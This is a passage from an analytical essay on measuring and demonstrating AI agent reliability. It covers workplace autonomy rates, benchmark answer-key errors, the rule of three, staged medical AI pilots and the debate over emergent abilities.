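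Consistency has risen slowly partly because of the formula used to measure it. Outcome consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate, so an agent that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time drops from 1 to 0. A model can therefore become less consistent as it begins to solve hard tasks, of which GAIA has many.

On a fixed set of tasks, accuracy close enough to perfect guarantees consistent outcomes. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its average outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)². That minimum is 0 at 50 percent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 percent, 0.96 at 99 percent and 0.9996 at 99.99 percent. The Princeton result describes agents that still fail often, so it does not imply that an agent with four nines could be erratic.

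High accuracy does not guarantee other properties, such as robustness and safety. An agent that succeeds 99.99% of the time on standard instructions may succeed only 99% of the time when customers word their requests oddly, and its one failure in 10,000 may still be a disaster.

Results from newer models partly support the Princeton finding. In the auditing benchmark described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5 was more than twice as accurate as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its successful runs were no more likely to be on tasks it passed every time. That share was about 64 percent for both models. But Opus passed every run on more than twice as many tasks, so an owner could hand over many more tasks to it.

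Predictability matters for unattended work because it allows selective review. Suppose the 99 percent reliable agent in the office example flags 5 percent of its actions as doubtful, and those include 95 of its 100 daily failures. Checking the 500 flagged actions costs $500 and the five missed failures cost $5,000, for a total of $5,500, just over half the cost of checking everything. The unflagged actions are right 99.95 percent of the time, which is above the threshold for dropping review.

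This requires an agent that can tell its good work from its bad work, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. Calibration only requires that work the agent rates as 80 percent certain be right 80 percent of the time. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time and always reports 99 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer find the errors. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, a summary of the evaluation, suggests that developers have not yet made discrimination and consistency explicit targets.

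### How much work do agents finish without help?

AI companies have recently begun to publish figures on their own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks given to them by the company's researchers without anybody stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent.

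The success rate depends heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, and 25 percent of the time when they wrote code for running finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). None of these figures reaches one nine (90 percent). The doubling of the success rate from 23 to 46 percent cut failures by 30 percent, a gain of 0.15 of a nine.

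OpenAI cautioned that better models may not explain the whole increase, because its researchers may have changed what they delegate. A task that needs help can also still succeed. The company's September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. An AI system classified the outcomes, and the researchers left out tasks it was uncertain about.

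By the break-even rule, an agent that fails 54 percent of the time should run without review only if a failure costs less than about twice as much as a review. Some research tasks may qualify, since a failed experiment often wastes little beyond computing time. Agents that fail this often are already valuable when supervised. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would, hypothetically, have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months.

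However, the way people supervise agents is changing. For each researcher at OpenAI, agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day. Nobody can follow that much work action by action, so people have to check results or wait for an agent to ask for help.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer the AI or contribute to the work, although AI wrote most of its production code. Some engineers may have stepped in because they wanted a different design or because company rules required it, so the 88 percent is not an error rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind, later credited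 AI's help in building its successors for much of the lab's recent progress, but said that people would keep oversight.

### Naam's critique of benchmark horizons

The workplace figures are much lower than METR's time horizons, which run to many hours. Naam argues from this gap that benchmark charts badly mislead people about what AI can do at work. For September 2026, Naam puts the leading models' 80 percent horizon at 26.7 hours on METR's scale. That is 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps mentioned earlier come from comparing the same models on both measures.

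OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table uses the midpoint of each time band on a logarithmic scale and, for each month, the METR logistic curve that passes through the two points.

| Month | Success, 2–4 h tasks | Success, 4–8 h tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

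The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon hardly changed. This fits Naam's claim that progress at 80 percent success has been much slower in actual work than on benchmarks. But 16 minutes is far outside the range of the data, and two points determine the curve.

One of the three objections Naam responds to is that the benchmark side of the comparison may be wrong. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks, into METR horizons instead of using METR's own measurements of the models. The 26.7-hour figure is also beyond the range that METR can measure reliably. But an error in the conversion would have to be very large to remove a 33-fold gap.

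Another objection is that even a perfect agent would fail some workplace tasks because they are impossible, such as a researcher's request for an experiment that cannot work. If one in five of OpenAI's delegated tasks was impossible in October, the same calculation gives an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes on the rest, which is nearly three times as long and would shrink the 33-fold gap to about 12-fold.

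The two sides may also have different people in mind. OpenAI's estimates may describe researchers who know their own code. If those researchers need a third of the time that METR's newcomers would, that would explain another factor of three. Both corrections together would leave about a fourfold gap. Both corrections are guesses, but much of the gap could come from differences in what each side counts as a task and as an hour.

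The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates its model Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. The estimate doesn't measure how often Claude succeeds alone, so it can't settle whether Anthropic is far ahead. Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

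The workplace numbers are more useful than the benchmark numbers for deciding whether to remove a reviewer, because they cover vague requests and unfamiliar systems. But they are pessimistic in one respect, because a run that might have succeeded is counted as needing help if a researcher steps in early out of impatience or caution.

### What companies allow

Many companies let agents work alone but check the result before it takes effect. Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), in *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, describe how Google engineers left an agent working for 11 hours to speed up a large program with nearly 17,000 automatic tests. In the morning, the engineers had only six optimisations to review, which was little work compared with what the agent had done. They accepted two and rejected four. The two they kept cut the time needed to prepare long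 sessions by about 40 percent and the time to load the software by 21 percent.

Fewer companies plan to let AI agents change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75 percent of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents either allowed some unreviewed changes or were preparing to do so within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent. Only 32 percent already allowed unreviewed changes, and only for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20 to 42 percent.

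The two surveys drew on different groups of self-selected respondents, and the August one had only 140, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The share also fell among those who make the final purchasing decisions, from 88 to 61 percent. Plumb found no clear cause, but many of the companies had reason to doubt their own tests. Among respondents whose organisations test AI systems before release, 61 percent said that at least one system had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year.

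## How can anyone show that a system has reached 99.99 percent?

Many tests are too short to show whether a system has four nines of reliability. Suppose an office tests its agent on 500 actions and finds no mistakes. The agent may have five nines, but an agent that fails on average once in 200 actions would also make no mistakes in about 8 percent of such tests.

Let *q* be the true failure rate. The chance that *n* independent trials contain no failure is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which is the *pⁿ* formula again. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes, so we can look for the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5 percent:

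(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*q* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −*q* for small *q*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would pass all *n* trials less than 5 percent of the time. The probability that the system is that good also depends on how plausible that was before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

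| Success rate to show | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 780,000 |

A test that allows no failures often rejects good systems. A system with exactly four nines has a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, and even one with five nines has a 74 percent chance. If the test instead allows up to three failures in 78,000 trials, the system with five nines passes 99 percent of the time.

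A benchmark of 500 questions can't distinguish 99.9 percent reliability from 99.99 percent. A system with three nines gets a perfect score 61 percent of the time and a system with four nines 95 percent of the time, so a perfect score is the most likely result for both. A perfect score shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6 percent.

### Repeated and similar questions

The rule of three requires independent trials. Running the same 500 questions 60 times produces 30,000 answers, but it mostly measures performance on those 500 questions more precisely. On METR's tasks, for example, an agent's runs on a task usually all had the same result, so later runs added little information.

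Similar questions cause the same problem. If a test has *n* questions in groups of *m*, and the results of two questions from the same group have a correlation of ρ, then

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer writes 300 word problems and makes 100 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. If the versions of a problem always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1, and the 30,000 questions are worth only 300. A perfect score would then show two nines instead of four. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the effective sample is about 2,750, enough for three nines. (The formula is exact for the uncertainty of an average score and only a rough guide for a clean record.)

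The school arithmetic study described earlier used enough versions of each problem to measure reliability on that problem to 99.99 percent, but its results are weak evidence of reliability on other problems.

### Wrong answer keys

A test can't measure a failure rate much lower than the error rate of its answer key. If 1 percent of the key's answers are wrong, a system with three nines scores about 98.9 percent, one with four nines scores about 98.99 percent, and a perfect one scores 99 percent. A system that scores 100 percent must have given the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because it saw the key in training.

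Even careful people can't easily write an answer key accurate enough to test for four nines. By the figures in the previous section, they make errors in about 0.5 percent of simple actions, and a checker misses about a tenth of those. That leaves about 5 wrong answers in 10,000, five times as many as a system with four nines would give.

Developers often retire a benchmark when scores reach about 95 percent and blame the remaining errors on the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked whether the key was at fault in fifteen older benchmarks, in most cases using a random sample of the questions. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if at least one model disagreed with the key. They corrected wrong answers in the key and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

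In the fourteen text-only benchmarks, 336 of 3,062 questions (11 percent) were faulty. Most of these were badly written, and only 26 had a wrong answer in the key.

| Benchmark | Questions sampled | Faulty | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
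| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Faulty questions therefore explained about half of the apparent errors on GSM8K and three quarters of those on SVAMP, but the rest were real. None of the 24 model versions tested, all from January 2025 or earlier, answered every cleaned GSM8K question correctly. One Winograd question described someone stirring coffee with a pen until "it got full of ink", and several leading models wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

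The cleaned benchmarks are too small to show many nines of reliability. They contain 100 to 274 questions each, so a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 to 3 percent, depending on the benchmark's size. The cleaning method also misses any faulty question for which all the models give the same answer as the key. Experts can make mistakes when they correct keys, too. Vendrow and colleagues compared 100 of their questions with another group's corrections and found one right answer that an expert had changed to a wrong one.

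Later audits have found the same problem in harder benchmarks. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 152 cases from three physics benchmarks and blamed 148 on the benchmark or the grading software and four on the models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-examined a set of difficult images and found that 42 to 48 percent of the five most accurate models' errors were on images with questionable labels.

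Better models make such audits easier, because a question that many strong models are marked wrong on may itself be faulty. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) turns this into a statistical indicator, which improves as more models are tested. It also recommends checking for leaked test data when a model often matches the answer key on questions where stronger models don't.

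Programs can compute answers more reliably than people can write them. Vendrow and colleagues inspected three program-generated logic benchmarks and found no faulty questions in two of them. But programs can also have common-cause errors. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traced mistakes shared by the processes for generating and replaying reference answers. Audits need checking too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a scoring program that looked for two possible answers among a model's fifty most likely words. On most questions it found neither and used a default answer, so the model appeared completely unaffected by changes in wording.

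### The limits of testing

Aviation engineers faced a much harder version of this problem decades ago. Critical aircraft software may be allowed less than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that a system just meeting this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need three times as long without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the system meets the target.

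One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 percent of inputs after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the twenty-third bug would appear only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

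Combining several programs doesn't avoid the problem, because the benefit depends on their failing independently. Butler and Finelli pointed out that no practical experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates, because testers would have to observe the programs failing together.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) wrote in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually don't rigorously demonstrate that it is as dependable as required. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later wrote that the levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level, but also says that such tests can hardly demonstrate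 ultra-high reliability.

It is similarly hard to show that self-driving cars have a low death rate. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that a developer would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate safety. The death rate for human drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars do no worse would take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death.

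The larger figures come from a more precise comparison. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths, and a car that is 20 percent safer would cause about 43. That difference is just large enough to distinguish from chance. Detecting a 5 percent improvement would take 94 billion miles by the same calculation.

When RAND published its report, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site. Waymo's fleet now covers 275 million miles in about 16 months, but only because the company already carries passengers, whereas RAND asked how to demonstrate safety before release.

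Four nines per action is a far easier target than these. A thousand copies of an office agent could complete 30,000 one-hour tasks in 30 hours. Checking the results is harder. If an expert needs 15 minutes for each, checking them all takes 7,500 hours, or almost four years of full-time work. Showing four nines is therefore practical for tasks that software can check, but expensive for most others.

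### Can other evidence replace trials?

Engineers can learn more from each trial by choosing difficult cases. Suppose 1 percent of an office's invoices are in foreign currencies, and the agent processes 300 of these without a mistake. Its failure rate on foreign invoices is then probably below 1 percent, in which case those invoices add less than 0.01 percentage points to its overall failure rate. If the agent had processed invoices as they arrived, it would have needed 30,000 to encounter 300 foreign ones.

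The other 99 percent of invoices still need about 30,000 trials without a failure, unless the office has some other reason to think they are safe. Stress tests therefore save work only if the testers know where failures are likely to be. They are better for proving that a system is unreliable than for proving that it is reliable. Vendrow and colleagues noticed that a model had confused the first of two events with the second, and generated more questions of that kind. Three models got over 85 percent of them wrong.

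Near misses are more common than failures, so they provide more data. An office could count the wrong payments that its agent drafts and then corrects. If the agent corrects nine out of ten, the drafts contain ten times as many errors as the payments that go out. But estimating failures from near misses requires the ratio between them to stay the same, and it may not. In Waymo's human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten such crashes, but there were three. The estimate would have been too high here, though it would be too low for a system that made crashes rarer but more severe.

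Testers can also use the probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next token. If a model gives the correct one-token answer a probability of 99.999 percent, its failure rate on that question is one in 100,000, and a tester can calculate this without asking the question 100,000 times. The tester can then average the failure rates over many questions.

The average may miss the rare questions that cause most of the failures. Suppose a model's error probability is one in 100,000 on nearly every question, but it always gets one question in 20,000 wrong. Its true failure rate is six in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 questions has only a 5 percent chance of including one of the bad ones, so the tester will usually estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. The method is also harder to use with reasoning models and agents, which can reach the same wrong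 result by countless routes.

A formal proof covers every possible input, so it doesn't need trials. Engineers can't currently prove that a large language model will always choose the right payee, but they might prove that a small program between the agent and the bank never releases more than $1,000 a day. Johnson and Butler warned in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are manageable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind. The proof also covers only what its specification describes, so a program that obeys the limit could still release $900 to the wrong person.

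### Staged release and Utah's AI prescriptions

Another option is to release a system gradually and use the early customers as trials, with people checking its work. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. Its stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), are as follows:

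- for the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it
- for up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards
- after that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation

To move to the next stage, the company needs at least 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

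If we count each patient as one trial, finding no failures in 100 patients puts the failure rate below about 3 percent, and finding none in 500 puts it below about 0.6 percent. A harm that affects one patient in 10,000 has only a 6 percent chance of appearing among the 600 patients combined.

The agreement target is looser still. Five disagreements in 100 cases would meet it, but the true disagreement rate could then be as high as 10 percent. A disagreement isn't necessarily a mistake, since two dermatologists may prefer different creams.

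These numbers are weak, but the pilot has other safeguards. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). By the break-even rule, a system whose failures do little harm needs fewer nines. I expect the short list of treatments to protect patients more than the record of the first 600 does.

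The third stage could in principle provide much stronger evidence, but the AI would have to issue 300,000 prescriptions for the sample to contain 30,000.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, covers a wider range of risks. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no failures, the average failure rate would be below 1.2 percent based on the first group and below 0.3 percent based on the second. But if each patient renews one drug, 1,250 patients average only six or seven per drug, so the system could be wrong about a rarely prescribed drug every time without the reviewers seeing a single case.

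### New versions and changed conditions

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system. When a developer replaces the model, the old record no longer applies directly, even if the new model is better on average. The new model may avoid nine out of ten of the old failures but fail on a kind of invoice that the old model always processed correctly.

Frequent model updates can make four nines impossible to demonstrate in practice. An office that checks 100 actions a day takes 300 days to collect the 30,000 trials it needs. If its supplier updates the model every three months, the office can collect only 9,000 trials on each version, which is enough to show about 3.5 nines.

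The office can save its old cases and run the new model on them. If the cases have known answers and the developer hasn't used them to train or adjust the model, getting all 30,000 right is as good evidence as before. Replaying is harder for an agent that negotiates with customers or changes live systems, because the people and systems would have responded differently to different actions.

Contracts can at least prevent unannounced changes. *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the Utah office's contract with Nolla, requires the company to follow the methods and safety protocols in its proposal, and all parties must sign any amendment.

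Reliability can also change when the model stays the same. Suppose an agent fails on 1 percent of foreign invoices and never on domestic ones. It has four nines of reliability while foreign invoices make up 1 percent of the total. If the company expands abroad and their share rises to 50 percent, the failure rate rises to 0.5 percent, or 2.3 nines. The office could not predict this from the old record, so it would have to keep checking some of the agent's work. At the new failure rate, a random sample of 600 invoices would have a 95 percent chance of containing at least one failure.

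## Is another nine a gain in capability?

If errors are permanent, an agent with 99 percent step accuracy completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.99 percent, it completes the task nine times out of ten. Only the second agent can do the task in the ordinary sense. It also succeeds more often than not on tasks of between about 70 and 6,900 steps, which the first agent usually fails. If capability means the set of tasks a system can do, two more nines increase it greatly.

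METR's time horizon already counts reliability as part of capability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better recovery from mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. In the sample of failed runs it examines, 12 of 31 by a version of GPT-4 failed because the model kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1.

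Sinha and colleagues also argue that people mistake slips for a lack of intelligence. Reasoning models that failed on long puzzles followed the correct plan for many steps before they went wrong, which suggests that they could find the right plan but slipped while carrying it out. Other researchers had concluded from these failures that the models only appear to think.

### Which scale?

One objection is that the size of the gain depends on how we measure it. The table compares two improvements, again assuming independent and permanent errors.

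| Measure | From 50% to 90% per step | From 99% to 99.99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| Percent correct | up 40 points | up 0.99 points |
| Failure rate | 5 times lower | 100 times lower |
| Nines | up 0.7 | up 2 |
| Horizon at 50% success | 1 to 7 steps | 69 to 6,931 steps |
| Success on a 10-step task | 0.1% to 35% | 90.4% to 99.9% |
| Success on a 1,000-step task | practically 0 to practically 0 | 0.004% to 90.5% |

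Which improvement is larger depends on the measure. The first is larger in percent correct and on ten-step tasks, and the second is larger on all the other measures.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of capability, as degrees do for temperature. If one person gets six questions right on a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50 percent better. Time horizons have the same problem. The 50 percent horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If equal increases in the horizon were equal gains in capability, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in nines, doubling the horizon adds only 0.3 of a nine if the hazard rate is constant.

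### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have argued about a similar problem since 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large language models have and small ones lack. Wei's later post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, stresses that these abilities are hard to predict by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), replied that many of these sudden jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Their explanation uses the *pⁿ* formula. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and accuracy per token rises from 50 to 70, 90 and 97 percent as models get larger. If only a perfect answer earns credit, the models score 0.1, 3, 35 and 74 percent, so the two smallest seem to lack the ability. If the test counts wrong tokens instead,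 the average falls steadily from 5 to 3, 1 and 0.3.

Models of the GPT-3 family had seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly, but the jump disappeared when researchers counted the edits needed to correct each answer. Even with the original all-or-nothing score, models that had seemed unable to do the sums scored above chance when tested on enough questions. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures. One required an exact match, and the other gave full or no credit depending on which multiple-choice option the model assigned the highest probability.

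Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They took image classifiers that improved smoothly with size and gave them credit only when they classified several images in a row correctly. The larger classifiers then appeared to have gained a new ability.

They did not claim that real jumps never happen, and later work found some that are harder to dismiss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* and compared them by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve sets of questions, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

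For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that each model gave to the right answer, which can change by any amount, and found the same threshold. A third measure, the Brier score, began to improve before the threshold. Du and colleagues replied that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task, so the two sides still disagreed partly about what to measure.

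*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also rejects the idea that the jumps disappear, and lists tasks such as modular arithmetic where they remain. It criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search for jumps. If four models of increasing size scored 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent, the result would fall below the cut-off for a jump, although the largest model is far ahead. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly together, and interprets this as a real reorganisation inside the models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claimed jump is more convincing if it survives changes of measure, prompt and data subset, and if researchers can find a mechanism behind it.

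The move from 99 to 99.99 percent needs no such mechanism. On a 1,000-step task, the average number of errors falls from 10 to 0.1, and a model could get there through many small improvements. But the person who ordered the task gets a usable result nine times in ten instead of almost never. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is also about what a measure shows about mastery of a task. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers can't use an answer with one wrong digit, even though it is only one edit away from the right one.

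All-or-nothing scores are often the right way to judge whether a system is useful. They are poor for forecasting when it will become useful, and Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smoother measures for that.

### What a particular use settles

A specific use usually determines which scale is right. For someone who needs a task of *n* steps completed, it is *pⁿ*. For someone who pays a fixed price per failure, it is the number of failures. For a regulator who allows one failure in 10,000, it is whether a system meets that limit. The regulator would require 99.99 percent, but wouldn't care about the difference between 99 and 99.9 percent or about a nine beyond 99.99.

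Lewis contrasts two extreme cases. An autopilot's controls may be useless until the last fraction of a percent is right. In scientific discovery, any success rate at all might be transformative, and a higher one would be helpful but not essential. An AI system that found a cure for one in every hundred diseases it tried would have about 0.004 of a nine and would still be one of the most valuable machines ever built.

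No single use determines how to measure capability in general, but we can count the tasks each nine brings within reach. Each nine lets a system complete tasks about ten times as long. Suppose there are as many tasks of 10 to 100 steps as of 100 to 1,000, and so on. Then each nine adds the same number of tasks, and counting nines is a fair way to measure capability. If longer tasks are rarer, each nine adds fewer tasks than the one before. But if tasks ten times as long are a tenth as common and ten times as valuable, each nine still adds the same total value.

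METR's tasks come close to the first case. Lewis finds that the horizon grows roughly exponentially with the total score on them, so each tenfold increase in the horizon adds about the same number of solved tasks. But this depends on which tasks METR put in the suite. Someone would have to count real jobs by length to know whether it holds for the economy, and many of those jobs would turn out not to be unbroken chains.

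### Slips and missing abilities

Another objection is that making fewer slips doesn't teach a system anything new. Suppose a 100-step project contains one step that requires an idea, and the agent finds that idea 20 percent of the time. If it gets each of the other 99 steps right 99 percent of the time, the project succeeds 7 percent of the time. With 99.99 percent accuracy on those steps, the project succeeds 19.8 percent of the time. Even perfect accuracy on them can't raise the success rate above 20 percent, or above zero if the agent never finds the idea.

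Kwa and colleagues found a good example in METR's own code. The task was to write simple comments in ten files, and a maintainer of the code took less than five minutes to do it. Three 2024 models made 30 attempts in total, and all of them failed. The task was too short for accumulated slips to be a likely cause. The models were familiar with the tools, but Kwa and colleagues thought the models struggled with the wider context of the project. Ord notes more generally that some tasks, such as certain spatial reasoning problems, are quick for people but hard for AI, so task length can't account for all gains in capability.

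Models also perform worse without clear feedback. In the 2025 paper, two of the tasks that were hardest for their length required the agent to guess a hidden mathematical function when each test of a guess was costly. In METR's November 2026 update, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics by rewarding correct results, which software can check within seconds. But it may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice.

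These weaknesses can shrink, though. METR rated the best models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Kwa and colleagues had earlier scored tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or limited resources. Each additional kind lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. But on tasks of less than an hour, the success rate rose by 40 points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half. However, none of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 kinds, and they estimate that writing a good research paper has between 9 and 15.

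Some researchers, including the Princeton group, measure capability and reliability separately because slips differ from missing abilities. Cotra reports, for example, that of 19 software tasks METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. The model was therefore able to solve another ten, but not dependably. Fewer slips would help most with those ten, and might not help with the five it never solved.

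Even so, a missing ability is hard to tell from a very unreliable one. An agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time fails six attempts in a row about a quarter of the time. By the rule of three, even the 30 failures on METR's commenting job show only that the average success rate was probably below 10 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the small models they tested could do sums that had seemed beyond them.

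Greater reliability in small steps can also make a model able to do larger tasks. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers, someone who knows the method only has to do several hundred easy operations without a mistake. A model that gets each operation right 99 percent of the time will practically never get the product right, while one that gets each right 99.99 percent of the time nearly always will. We can count the first model's failure as a slip if we look at the operations, or as a missing ability if we look at the product.

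Some ideas may have no such method behind them, but a system can still find them if it checks its own guesses well enough. Suppose that one guess in 1,000 is right and that the checker accepts every right guess. If it also accepts 1 percent of the wrong ones, it accepts about ten wrong guesses for each right one, so an accepted guess is right only 9 percent of the time. If it accepts 0.01 percent of the wrong ones, an accepted guess is right 91 percent of the time. The checker's two extra nines make the system a dependable source of ideas. This can work in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof, but not for choosing a research direction, because the checker would need the judgement that the model lacks.

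Lewis points out that the best chess programs never lose to a person. This is partly because they find moves that no human would, but more because they don't make clear mistakes. Judged only by its odds of winning, such a program might be a million times better than the world champion. Lewis thinks most people would hesitate to call it that much better, because avoiding mistakes is a large part of playing well but not all of it.

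### When the surroundings fail

Steps can fail for reasons other than the agent's own errors. Websites go down, databases contain wrong entries, and customers give the wrong address. Suppose such problems ruin 0.1 percent of steps whatever the agent does.

| Agent's error rate | Total failure rate per step | Horizon at 50% success | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 63 | 0.002% |
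| 0.1% | 0.2% | 346 | 13.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 630 | 33.3% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 686 | 36.4% |
| 0 | 0.1% | 693 | 36.8% |

Reducing the agent's error rate from 1 to 0.01 percent now cuts the whole system's error rate tenfold rather than a hundredfold. The 1,000-step task that seemed to become routine succeeds only a third of the time. The agent's fifth nine raises that success rate by 3 percentage points, and all later nines combined add less than half a point.

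An agent can handle many of these failures, however, for example by waiting for a website to come back or noticing that a postcode and a street don't match. Most of the models in the Princeton evaluation handled frequent tool failures well. If the agent in the table could recover from nine out of ten outside problems, the limit would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent, and two more nines in the agent's own work would again be worthwhile. Owners also have more reason to repair a bad database once it causes most of the failures. When the agent itself fails on 1 percent of steps, a perfect database would remove only a tenth of the errors.

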